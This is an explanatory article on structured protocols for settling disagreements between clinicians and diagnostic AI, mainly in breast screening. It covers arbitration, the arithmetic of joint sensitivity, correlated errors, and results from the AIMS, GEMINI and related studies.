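# Structured review of disagreements between clinicians and AI in diagnosis: protocols and measured outcomes

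## What a structured review of human-AI disagreements is

A structured discrepancy review is a fixed procedure for cases where a doctor and diagnostic software disagree about a patient. It sends defined kinds of disagreement to a second look and names the person or panel who settles them. Doctors increasingly work alongside software that makes its own assessment of the same patient. In breast screening, the software scores each mammogram for suspicion of cancer, and it may flag a shadow that the doctor passes, or the reverse. In a clinic, a large language model (a program trained on text that answers in ordinary prose) may propose a different diagnosis from the doctor's.

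A discrepancy, or disagreement, occurs when two assessments of the same case differ on a finding, a diagnosis or an action. The case is then called discordant. Neither term implies that either assessor is right. Hospitals had procedures for disagreements between people long before AI arrived, and the protocols for AI borrow heavily from those procedures.

### How clinicians review each other

Breast screening has the most formal version of structured review. Under double reading, two readers assess the same images before anyone decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The NHS Breast Screening Programme (2024) makes double reading mandatory in England and lets each service decide which cases go to arbitration, a further review that makes the final decision. Cases usually go to arbitration because the readers disagree, but a service that recalls too many women may also arbitrate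 cases on which both readers saw something. A third reader or a small panel arbitrates.

Arbitration substantially reduced recall at 33 English centres that screened 805,206 women, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%. With arbitration, it was 4.08%. Double reading with consensus or arbitration also finds roughly six cancers per 1,000 women, compared with five for a single reader, according to an evidence table from the European Commission.

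How often two readers disagree depends a good deal on what counts as disagreement. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that readers at a Dublin centre differed over whether to refer the woman in 1.3% of 187,333 screens. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) reports disagreement for 7.4% of 487,118 women in Norway. But Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 to 5, and a case goes to a consensus discussion even if one reader gives a 2 ("probably benign") and the other a 1. Readers dismissed three quarters of the discordant cases at consensus.

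In hospital radiology at night, a trainee issues a provisional report, the emergency team acts on it, and a consultant (a senior specialist) checks it in the morning. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, counted the changes consultants made at Nottingham University Hospitals over three weeks in 2022. Of 993 CT and MRI examinations, 144 (14.5%) had a discrepancy, most of them minor. In 56 cases (5.6% of all examinations), the change could have altered the patient's management, and 18 of those (1.8%) were major. In four in five of the 56, the trainee had not mentioned the finding. Two years later, a search of the records of patients whose reports were discordant found no documented harm, perhaps because the morning check came in time, though the study's design cannot establish that.

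Departments also hold discrepancy meetings, at which staff review past cases and ask whether anyone made an error, whether it points to a wider fault, and whether it harmed the patient. Salem, Abdulvahab and colleagues (2025) reviewed two years of minutes from Wigan and Salford for *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* and found 26 confirmed discrepancies among 38,824 specimens, a rate of 0.06%. The Nottingham trainees' rate was about two hundred times higher, but the two rates are not a fair comparison of reliability, because a discrepancy rate depends on how cases are checked as well as on how accurate the readers are. In Nottingham a consultant checked practically every report, whereas in Wigan and Salford a case was counted only if somebody noticed it and brought it to a meeting.

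### Disagreement is not error

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists tries to distinguish errors from discrepancies in the consultation draft of its *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026). The draft defines an "error" as a definite mistake, in which the finding was present and a reasonable body of radiologists would be expected to have identified it. A "discrepancy" is a difference of opinion that reasonable practitioners might have. Researchers commonly use "discrepancy" more broadly, to cover both cases until someone has determined which it was.

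Finding out who was right requires a reference standard, which is the evidence that investigators accept as the truth about a case, such as a biopsy, years of follow-up or expert judgment. The only reference standard in the Nottingham audit was the consultant's judgment, so Dean and colleagues define their discrepancies as "consultant-perceived". If a consultant wrongly corrected a trainee, the audit still counted a discrepancy. Expert opinion after the event can also be unreliable. The meetings in Wigan and Salford discussed 32 cases and decided that six of them were not discrepancies. Mucci, Murray and colleagues (2013) had noticed that radiologists at their own meetings scored the same case differently on a scale from "no error" to "major error", so they measured the variation over 161 scored events in *Interrater variation in scoring radiological discrepancies*. The 2026 draft does not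 allow discrepancies to be scored at all.

The draft offers a "human–AI disagreement matrix" for AI, a grid that crosses whether the human was correct with whether the AI was correct. On a yes-or-no question, the human and the AI disagree in only two of the four cells. They agree in the other two, and in one of those they are both wrong. Staff in the reporting room can't tell this shared mistake from a correct agreement, and a rule triggered only by disagreement will miss it.

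### Five choices that define a protocol

A protocol that pairs a clinician with an AI must specify whether they assess the case independently, which goes first, what triggers a review, who makes the final diagnosis, and whether anyone learns how the case turned out.

Good evidence on independence comes from human readers in breast screening. Screening software in England can hide the first reader's decision from the second, and some centres use this option. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared centres that did and did not use it, across 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, a blinded second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases and an unblinded one in 33.0%. Some unblinded readers probably went along with their colleague. When they did, the case also missed a third opinion, because disagreement is what sends a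 case to arbitration. Blinding was associated with slightly fewer final recalls (3.96% against 4.16%) and about the same number of cancers found. Some of the gap in recalls must come from differences between centres, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to influence them, also recalled fewer women at the blinded centres. When software takes the first reader's place, the corresponding worry is automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny.

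The order of reading matters mainly because a radiologist who has already seen the AI's mark may not be able to judge the images independently. The 2026 draft standards therefore advise reporters to look at the images and form an impression before they open the AI output. Another consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, recommends that the AI analysis be complete and available before the human starts. A radiologist can follow both by leaving the result unopened at first, though this takes some discipline when busy. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol go further and argue for dividing the work. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, their editorial suggests that the AI might prepare the case for the radiologist, the radiologist might read first and leave the report to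 the AI, or each might take different cases. When only one of them assesses a case, there is no disagreement to review.

An image-reading AI typically produces a score and flags cases that score above a threshold, called its operating point. If a department lowers that point, the AI flags more people and disagrees with the human readers more often, which can trigger more reviews. A protocol can send every disagreement to review, only the serious ones, or only AI-only flags, which are findings that the AI marks as suspicious and the human readers do not. A protocol can also review cases where there was no disagreement. Babar, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*, describe the routine at their own company, which reports about 85% of lung screening scans in NHS England. The company selects a random 5% of negative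 reports for a second reading. If the second reader is less than satisfied, the case goes to a panel whose members see neither that reader's verdict nor one another's.

Who settles the case can be the original reader, who looks again and either accepts the AI's finding or overrules it, meaning decides against it after seeing it. It can also be somebody new. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared these two arrangements by recombining recorded judgments from ten datasets, four of them medical. In one arrangement a person received the AI's advice and made the final call. In the other, human and AI judged separately and a second human, who had not seen the AI's answer, broke any tie. The two differed in about a third of cases, and what happened next depended on who was right:

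| When human and AI disagree | Original person, advised by the AI | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI is correct: share who side with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong: share who reject its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who already had an opinion mostly kept it, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right in more of the disagreements (21% of all cases) than it was wrong (13%), so the tiebreaker was more accurate, by about 4.5 percentage points over all ten datasets. These shares imply that tiebreakers settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with about 52% for advised people. The advantage depends on the AI being right fairly often when it disagrees. If the percentages in the table stay fixed, the advantage disappears once the AI is wrong in more than about 53% of disagreements, and in screening, where very few people have the disease, most cases flagged only by the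 AI are false alarms. The tiebreaker also takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The last choice is whether anyone learns the outcome. This step is easy to leave out because the day's work gets done without it, but if nobody collects outcomes, nobody can tell whether the people who settle disagreements are keeping the right cases. English screening services review interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* presents this review as useful mainly for teaching the readers. The lung screening company reports each panel verdict to the original reader. For AI, the 2026 draft standards call for significant misses to also go to the vendor and the hospital's safety officer.

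### A worked example

The following example is constructed, with round numbers, and describes no real programme. Of 1,000 people, 10 have cancer. A human reader has a sensitivity of 80%, which is the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, so the reader finds 8 of the 10. The reader's specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared, is 95%, which leaves about 50 false alarms among the 990 healthy people. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the disease: 8 out of 57.5, or 14%. The AI has the same sensitivity and a specificity of 93%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing the reader missed a cancer gives no hint about whether the AI missed it too. Multiplying the rates gives the expected numbers:

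| | 10 people with cancer | 990 people without |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Only the reader flags | 1.6 | 46.0 |
| Only the AI flags | 1.6 | 65.8 |
| Neither flags | 0.4 | 874.7 |

The two middle rows are the discordant cases, about 115 in total, of which only about 3 are cancers. The reviewer therefore looks at some 36 people for each cancer. The Norwegian figures are similar. There, 35,818 discordant screens contained 697 cancers that the programme then found, about one in 51. The bottom row includes 0.4 cancers that both the human and the AI miss, which a review of disagreements cannot find.

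Now let the protocol recall everyone whom both flag, clear everyone whom neither flags, and hand the rest to a reviewer. Write *q* for the share of discordant cancers that the reviewer keeps, in other words recalls. The process finds 6.4 + 3.2*q* of the 10 cancers, so

joint sensitivity = 0.64 + 0.32*q*.

If the reviewer dismisses every discordant cancer, sensitivity is 64%, and if the reviewer keeps them all, it is 96%. The process beats a single reader's 80% only if the reviewer keeps more than half of them (*q* > 0.5). The same threshold holds for any sensitivity *s* that reader and AI share, because the joint sensitivity is *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*q*, which equals *s* at *q* = 0.5. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would therefore match the single reader on cancers but would produce more false alarms, since matching the reader's 50 requires dismissing about 59% of the healthy discordant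 people.

*q* is hard to measure in practice, but the Norwegian data allow a rough estimate for human consensus. The consensus discussion recalled 697 discordant cancers. Among the women whose discordant screens it dismissed, 97 developed an interval cancer and another 243 had a cancer found at the next screening round. Counting only the interval cancers as losses puts *q* at 88%, and counting both groups puts it at 67%. Some of the later cancers were probably not yet visible at the first screen, so 67% is probably an underestimate. Both estimates are above one half, but they don't show whether people do as well when the other opinion comes from a machine.

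According to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance, an arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of screen reading and can only improve specificity. The formula shows that this is true compared with recalling everyone whom either party flags, which has a sensitivity of 96% here, because an arbitrator can remove cancers from the recalled group but cannot add any. Compared with a single reader, arbitration can add cancers that the reader missed. The same joint process can therefore look like a gain or a loss depending on which baseline an investigator picks, where the baseline is the practice without the joint process.

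Many trials of AI test for non-inferiority in accuracy rather than improvement. They check whether the new process is less accurate than the old one by no more than a margin set in advance. The hoped-for benefit is fewer readings or a shorter turnaround time, measured from a stated start, such as the scan, to a stated end, such as the signed report.

### When both miss the same cases

The assumption that clinicians and AI err independently was optimistic, because some cases, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue, are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites mammography research in which AI also had difficulty with the lesions that radiologists found difficult. It also cites a software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The tiebreakers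 in the ten datasets had not seen the AI's answers, yet they rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, which suggests that people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

Suppose that half of the cancers the reader misses are also missed by the AI. Each still has a sensitivity of 80%, but of the 10 cancers, both now find 7, both miss 1, and they disagree on only 2. Joint sensitivity becomes 0.70 + 0.20*q*. The break-even stays at one half, but the ceiling drops from 96% to 90%, and a reviewer who keeps 80% of discordant cancers reaches 86% instead of about 90%. If the two miss exactly the same cancers, sensitivity is 80% whatever the reviewer does. The number of disagreements barely changes, from 115 to 114 if the false alarms stay the same, so a department that tracked only its discrepancy rate would not notice the difference. The reader and the AI can also raise the same false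 alarms, which go straight to recall unless the service arbitrates agreed positives, as some English services do.

Amoei and colleagues propose measuring how often clinicians and a model err on the same cases before a hospital adopts the model. Clinicians record their own diagnosis, the model runs on the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. They coincide in 1.5%, about twice as often. The idea is sound, but it requires very large samples. If passing requires the whole margin of uncertainty to lie below 1.2 times the chance rate, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many cases against a reference standard.

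In Norway, 735 of the 911 interval cancers had followed two negative readings. Many of these tumours were probably invisible at the time, since reviews in which readers knew where to look have found only 20% to 25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammograms. Consensus could not have caught any that were visible, because the two readers had agreed. Rereading agreed negatives could catch some. In the constructed example with independent errors, this would mean rereading 875 people's results to find 0.4 cancers. A random 5% sample, like the one in lung screening, would include one of those cancers for about every 50,000 people screened. A sample of that size can show a department how well its readers are performing, but it will help very few of the patients whose cancers were missed.

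## AI as second reader with human arbitration: the AIMS study

The least disruptive way to bring AI into English breast screening is to let it replace one of the two human readers. A person still reads every mammogram, and a panel still arbitrates. Several earlier evaluations of this arrangement simulated the arbitration, which meant guessing how a panel would react to the AI's opinion. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, gave the cases to real panels instead. Their study is part of the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening) research programme. Google made the software and employs some of the authors, but public research money funded the study.

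### How the arbitration worked

The study used old mammograms from 50,000 women aged 50 to 70, half from each of two London screening centres. The software could not process 8.7% of the cases, for reasons such as breast implants or more than the standard four images, and a few others had incomplete records. This left 45,602 women, all included in both arms of the study.

The human arm used the opinions that two readers had recorded at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. The software analysed the four images and drew a box around any area that scored above its operating point. A woman with at least one box counted as flagged. The panels saw the boxes but not the scores. Google had set the operating point separately for each centre, using 10,000 cases that the investigators then excluded from the study.

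The two centres use different rules for arbitration, and the study kept both. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers flag for recall goes straight to the assessment clinic. Centre 2 arbitrates every case that either reader flags for recall, even if both do. These rules produced 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

Twenty-two accredited readers from the two centres settled the disagreements, working in pairs. Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the first reader's written opinion, along with either the second reader's opinion or the AI's boxes, and agreed on whether to recall the woman. This order let them form their own view before seeing the AI's, as the Royal College of Radiologists' draft advises. But they saw the AI's answer before deciding, unlike the independent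 tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' comparison, and they always knew that it came from software. The images were years old, so the decisions affected no patients.

The pairs also arbitrated the human arm afresh, although the centres' real decisions were on record. Readers may behave differently in a study than in a clinic, and fresh arbitration meant that any such effect fell on both arms. In the human arm, the pairs turned down 26 cancers that the centres had found at the time. The AI arm found one fewer cancer than the freshly arbitrated human arm, but it would have found 27 fewer than the human arm under the centres' original decisions.

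### What arbitration did to accuracy

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI on its own with the first human reader for 115,973 women at five screening services, including the two in London. The AI had higher sensitivity than the reader (54.1% versus 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). It also flagged 25.0% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, which suggests that it could bring some diagnoses forward by months or years if the panel upheld its flags.

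These sensitivities look low because of how both studies count cancers. A woman counts as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the screen, which covers the three years between English screening rounds plus three extra months. In the arbitration study, 723 women met this definition. The original screen had found 352 of the cancers, another 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next round. The centres had cleared the women in the last two groups, so the original process had a sensitivity of 352/723, or 48.7%. Many of the other 371 cancers were probably invisible or very faint at the original screen. The investigators included them to test whether the AI would lead to earlier detection, so a sensitivity near 50% is expected.

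The counts below follow from the percentages Warren and colleagues report. "Before" means at least one of the two readers flagged the case, and "after" means the process ended in a recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
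| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Arbitration reduced the AI arm's lead in cancers detected from 70 to nine. It also removed false alarms, as intended, especially from the AI arm, which had more of them. Kelly and colleagues had modelled a 17.7% rise in cancer detection when the AI replaces a reader at services that arbitrate every recall, but their model did not include the arbitration panel's decisions.

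Warren and colleagues set the non-inferiority margin at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. The AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. A substantial loss of cancers is therefore unlikely, but the result is also compatible with no gain. The margin was much too generous for specificity. Among 44,879 women without cancer, five points means about 2,240 additional false alarms. The human arm produced only about 1,600 in total, so the AI arm could have more than doubled the false alarms and still passed. Its actual specificity was 0.3 points higher, with the whole gain coming from centre 1. Warren and colleagues accept that future studies should consider different margins for the two measures.

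The human arm has a built-in advantage in the first row of the table. A cancer counts as found at the original screen only if a human reader flagged it and the centre then recalled the woman. The human arm therefore has all 352 before arbitration, and the AI arm can at most match that. When the AI flagged a woman whom both human readers had cleared, nobody called her in for tests. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study with the same limitation, acknowledges that such a reference standard can skew accuracy in favour of the human readers.

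Long follow-up partly corrects this bias, because a cancer that the AI flagged early may be diagnosed within the 39 months and then count as a correct detection. But a slow-growing tumour that human readers missed again at the next round would still count as a false alarm. The effect on sensitivity is probably small in the arbitration study, because the AI arm shares its first reader with the human arm and so starts with 349 of the 352. The bias matters more when investigators evaluate the AI alone, as Kelly and colleagues did.

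A trial whose decisions affect patients' care avoids part of the problem, because women whom the panel recalls on the AI's advice are tested at once. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes such a trial, EDITH, which began inviting women in November 2026. It is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and will test whether one specialist is enough to read most mammograms. According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, the AI will assess the images before the human reading in one group and after it in another.

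### Readings saved, arbitrations added

Replacing the second reader halves the number of human screening reads. The reduction is 46% if one also counts the women whose images the software cannot process, who still need two human readers. Against this, both centres had to arbitrate more:

| | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 (3.9% of women) | 2,158 (9.4%) | +142% |
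| Centre 2 (all recalls) | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) | +22% |

The two percentages differ so much mainly because the centres had different triggers for arbitration. Centre 2 already arbitrated every case that a second reader flagged, so a new second reader changes the total only by flagging more women. Centre 1 did not arbitrate cases on which both readers agreed, and two human readers often agreed. Kelly and colleagues record that second readers at both London services could see the first reader's decision, which the AI could not. Cooper and colleagues' comparison of blinded and unblinded centres suggests that some of the human agreement was deference to the first reader. If so, part of the increase at centre 1 comes from disagreements that would also have occurred if the human second readers had worked blind.

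Whether the AI arm saves time depends on how long an arbitration takes. Both AIMS papers assume that it takes five times as long as a single screening read. In their Methods, Kelly and colleagues attribute this ratio to a 2005 British study, in which an arbitration read averaged 132 seconds and a single radiologist's read averaged 25 seconds. On this assumption, Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI arm saves 36% of reading time at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2.

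Those two figures can be reproduced only by dividing the time saved by the time the human arm spends on screening reads, leaving out its arbitration time. With arbitration included, the saving is 33% at centre 1 and 34% at centre 2, so about a third is the better estimate. Kelly and colleagues' model for all five services, which includes arbitration time and the cases the software could not process, gives a similar saving of 32.1%, with 60.3% more arbitration reads.

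The time saving is also fairly robust to the assumption about how long arbitration takes. If an arbitration took ten times as long as a single read, the AI arm would still save about 22% of the time across the two centres, and the saving would disappear only if it took about 25 times as long. These percentages do not show whose time is saved. In some services radiographers do screening reads but do not arbitrate, so the AI would reduce their work and give more to the staff who arbitrate.

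All of this also depends on the AI flagging about as many women in live use as it did on the old images. In the winter of 2023–24, Kelly and colleagues ran the software silently at the two London services. Results were typically ready 17.7 minutes after the screen. At first the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they made the AI's operating point stricter, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

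The likely causes include a different mix of patients and newer equipment. In the older data, the AI had already flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3% on the previous model. If a department adopted the protocol and then replaced its machines, its arbitration list could grow without any change in the women it screens.

### The 93 overruled cancers

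In the AI arm, arbitration panels rejected 117 cancers that at least one reader had flagged. The AI had flagged 93 of them, and only the first human reader had flagged the other 24. Of those 93 cancers, 13 had been found at the original screen, 28 later appeared as interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

The panels may have distrusted good advice. Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026) took this view, reporting that doctors had found the AI's assessments harder to trust. Xi and Golden (2026), in Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, lean the same way and call for work on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. Alternatively, the advice may have been correct, in that the woman had or would develop cancer, but not good enough to act on.

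The position of the AI's boxes matters a great deal here. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 cases, the AI had boxed only the cancer. In 20, it had boxed the cancer and at least one harmless area, and in four women with more than one cancer, it had found one and missed another. In the remaining 36, every box was in the wrong place. In the headline statistics, a flag counts as correct whenever the woman has cancer anywhere, but a panel shown a box over healthy tissue has good reason to reject it. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.12 for women without cancer, so even a correctly placed box often appeared alongside a misleading one.

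Even the 24 clean hits may not have been actionable. The experts marked the cancers knowing about the later diagnosis, and a reader without that knowledge might not have seen anything worth a recall, even where the AI's box was in the right place. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) reports relevant data from an American hospital, though with annual screening and a different AI threshold. Radiologists there reviewed 148 interval cancers and classed 17% as reading errors, 26% as having faint signs that someone could have acted on, and 22% as having signs too slight to act on. The AI flagged about 90% of the first two groups and 72% of the third.

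The panels could also compare the mammogram with the previous one, which the AI software does not use. An area that has looked the same for three years is less worrying than a new one. Earlier images existed for 75.3% of the overruled cancers, compared with 50.5% of all AI-arm arbitrations. Where they existed, the panels said these images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases (the paper's discussion section gives 71%).

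Earlier images probably misled the panels in some cases, but the gap between 75.3% and 50.5% may reflect which women went to arbitration. Women attending for the first time have no earlier images and have far more false alarms, so they are overrepresented in arbitration. In the companion study, 86% of all women had attended before, so 75% among women with cancer is not especially high. Earlier images also changed the decision in 60.0% of all AI-arm arbitrations that had them, nearly as often as in the overruled cancers.

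The AI flagged about 105 of the cancers that surfaced later, as interval cancers or at the next round, and the panels overruled it on 80 of them (76%). It also flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the panels overruled it at nearly the same rate, 2,307 times (74%). The panels were evidently good at recognising the cancers that the original screen had found, but they could hardly tell the AI's correct flags for later cancers from its false alarms. Distrust of the AI alone would not produce that pattern, because a distrustful panel that could see the tumours would still uphold a larger share of the correct flags.

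Panels in the human arm also rejected most of the later cancers that a human reader had flagged. They upheld 21 of 51 (41%), compared with 31 of 124 (25%) in the AI arm. If panels had upheld 41% in the AI arm too, that arm would have detected about 20 more cancers, and its sensitivity would have been roughly 52%. This probably overestimates the effect of distrust, since a tumour that one human has spotted is likely to be easier for the next human to see.

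The study found direct evidence of some distrust of the AI. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and their training with this software consisted of a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, which are often harmless), and twelve mentioned cases with earlier images. The pairs were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the overruled cancers, compared with 48% of AI-arm arbitrations generally. This difference is weak evidence of distrust, because a panel that has just rejected a flag will naturally report being dissatisfied with it.

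Better evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women that used different software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the consensus discussion recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the single-radiologist group. The panels dismissed the AI's flags more often, even though this works out at about 10 cancers for every 1,000 AI-only flags and 5 for every 1,000 flags from one radiologist. The researchers suspect that radiologists relied less on the AI than on a colleague, but add that the AI's cases may have had less obvious signs.

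On balance, weak advice from the AI explains most of the 93 cancers that it flagged and the panels dismissed, and the panels' distrust of the AI explains perhaps a minority. Telling the panels to trust the AI more would also have increased false alarms. If they had upheld every flag, they would have kept all 93 cancers but also recalled the 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for each cancer, and false alarms in the AI arm would have more than doubled.

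Those flags were still informative. Of the 2,400 women whom panels cleared against the AI's opinion, 3.9% were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study. That rate is low for a programme in which about a fifth of recalled women have cancer, but it might justify a lesser step than recall. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups. They also suggest software that considers earlier mammograms and shows a confidence value for each box. Better boxes would help under either explanation, because they would give a sceptical panel a reason to change its mind.

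### When readers know that the first opinion came from an AI

The AIMS panels always knew when an opinion came from an AI, so the study could not separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the opinion's quality. A smaller French experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), could separate them. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Each mammogram came with boxes drawn by a first reader, randomly chosen to be either an AI or one of five other radiologists. All boxes looked alike, and a separate random draw determined whether the second reader was told who had drawn them. The second reader could accept a box, dismiss it or add another, and their decision was final, without arbitration.

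Second readers corrected the first reader's errors in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not. They were also better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first opinion came from the AI. Most of this difference came from readers dismissing the AI's false alarms, so they showed little sign of automation bias.

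The doubled odds may not reflect suspicion of machines, because the AI made many errors that a radiologist recognises easily. Second readers dismissed 63% of its boxes around harmless large calcifications but only 21% of those around benign masses, which is consistent with the AIMS readers' complaint about calcifications. The evidence for the effect of disclosure is stronger because it comes from the random draw.

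Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, but none that a human had marked. Seven of the 13 were dismissed when the second reader knew that the AI had drawn the boxes, and six when the source was hidden. If the label had caused the dismissals, most should have fallen in the first group. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out an effect of the label, but they suggest that readers were reacting to what the AI had marked, or to the false marks around it. This agrees with the weaker-advice explanation of the AIMS cancers.

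Even after second readers' corrections, readings were less accurate when the AI read first than when a radiologist did, at the operating point that Sossavi and colleagues chose. The AI alone had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers, and second readers removed only part of the difference. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a radiologist.

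The conditions were also very different from ordinary screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier images to compare. Adjusted to a normal cancer rate, the readers' decisions would mean recalling 16.8% of women after a human first reading and 20.8% after an AI one, four or five times the recall rate in AIMS. Readers who expect cancer this often may look harder at every box, so the size of the disclosure effect may not carry over to a clinic where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The company that makes the software is also among the authors' affiliations.

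## AI alerts after a normal human reading: GEMINI and PRAIM

When AI replaces a reader, as in AIMS, a service saves reading time but may miss cancers that only that reader would have spotted. A more cautious protocol keeps both human readers and runs the AI after they have finished. The AI cannot cancel a recall, but if it flags a woman the readers cleared, someone checks her images again.

If human readers work as they did before, this protocol cannot miss a cancer they would have found, but it cannot prevent any of their false alarms either. Each additional cancer found requires some extra reviews and recalls, so the protocol's value depends largely on how many. Readers who know that software will check their normal results might also become slightly less careful, or more careful to avoid being caught in a mistake.

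### GEMINI's second look

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, which used this protocol in the NHS screening service in Aberdeen from February to October 2023. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled their disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the areas the AI had marked as suspicious outlined. They were told to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious ones.

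Of the 17,421 women who attended, 10,889 entered the evaluation. A coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, though their cancer detection and recall rates were almost the same as everyone else's. The software also excluded 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. The women who had these examinations could not benefit from the AI, so the gain across all women who attend would be somewhat smaller than the study's figures.

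Routine reading found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had cleared, about one in eight of all women screened. Senior readers reviewed these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Each additional cancer took about 122 reviews and five recalls. The positive predictive value of these recalls was 20%, close to the 21.9% for routine recalls.

According to European Commission figures, an ordinary second reader adds about one cancer per 1,000 mammograms read. Even if three people took part in every review, GEMINI needed only about 370 individual readings per additional cancer, so the extra work seems reasonable. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 11 cancers. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 70 and 245 reviews per additional cancer, counting each review once.

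Most reviews were quick:

| Time per review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63.0%) | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 (26.5%) | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 (8.5%) | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 (1.2%) | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (0.7%) | 5 | 0 |

The second look must increase overall reading time, because both original readings still take place and every review is added to them, although De Vries and colleagues conclude from these times that it does not. If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the reviews lasted about 12 hours in total, or a little over an hour per further cancer. With two or three people present, that adds roughly 7% to 10% to the time spent on first and second readings, assuming an ordinary reading takes the 59 seconds that the paper cites.

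The senior readers dismissed 1,290 flags. In 53.6% of these cases, they saw no notable change from the earlier mammograms. In another 30.2% the outlined area had benign features, and in 7.0% it contained calcium in a blood vessel. Most of the rest were old scars, areas doctors had already investigated, or areas where the readers saw nothing. Software that compared the current images with earlier ones might therefore avoid many of these reviews, though earlier images could mislead it, as they probably misled some of the AIMS panels.

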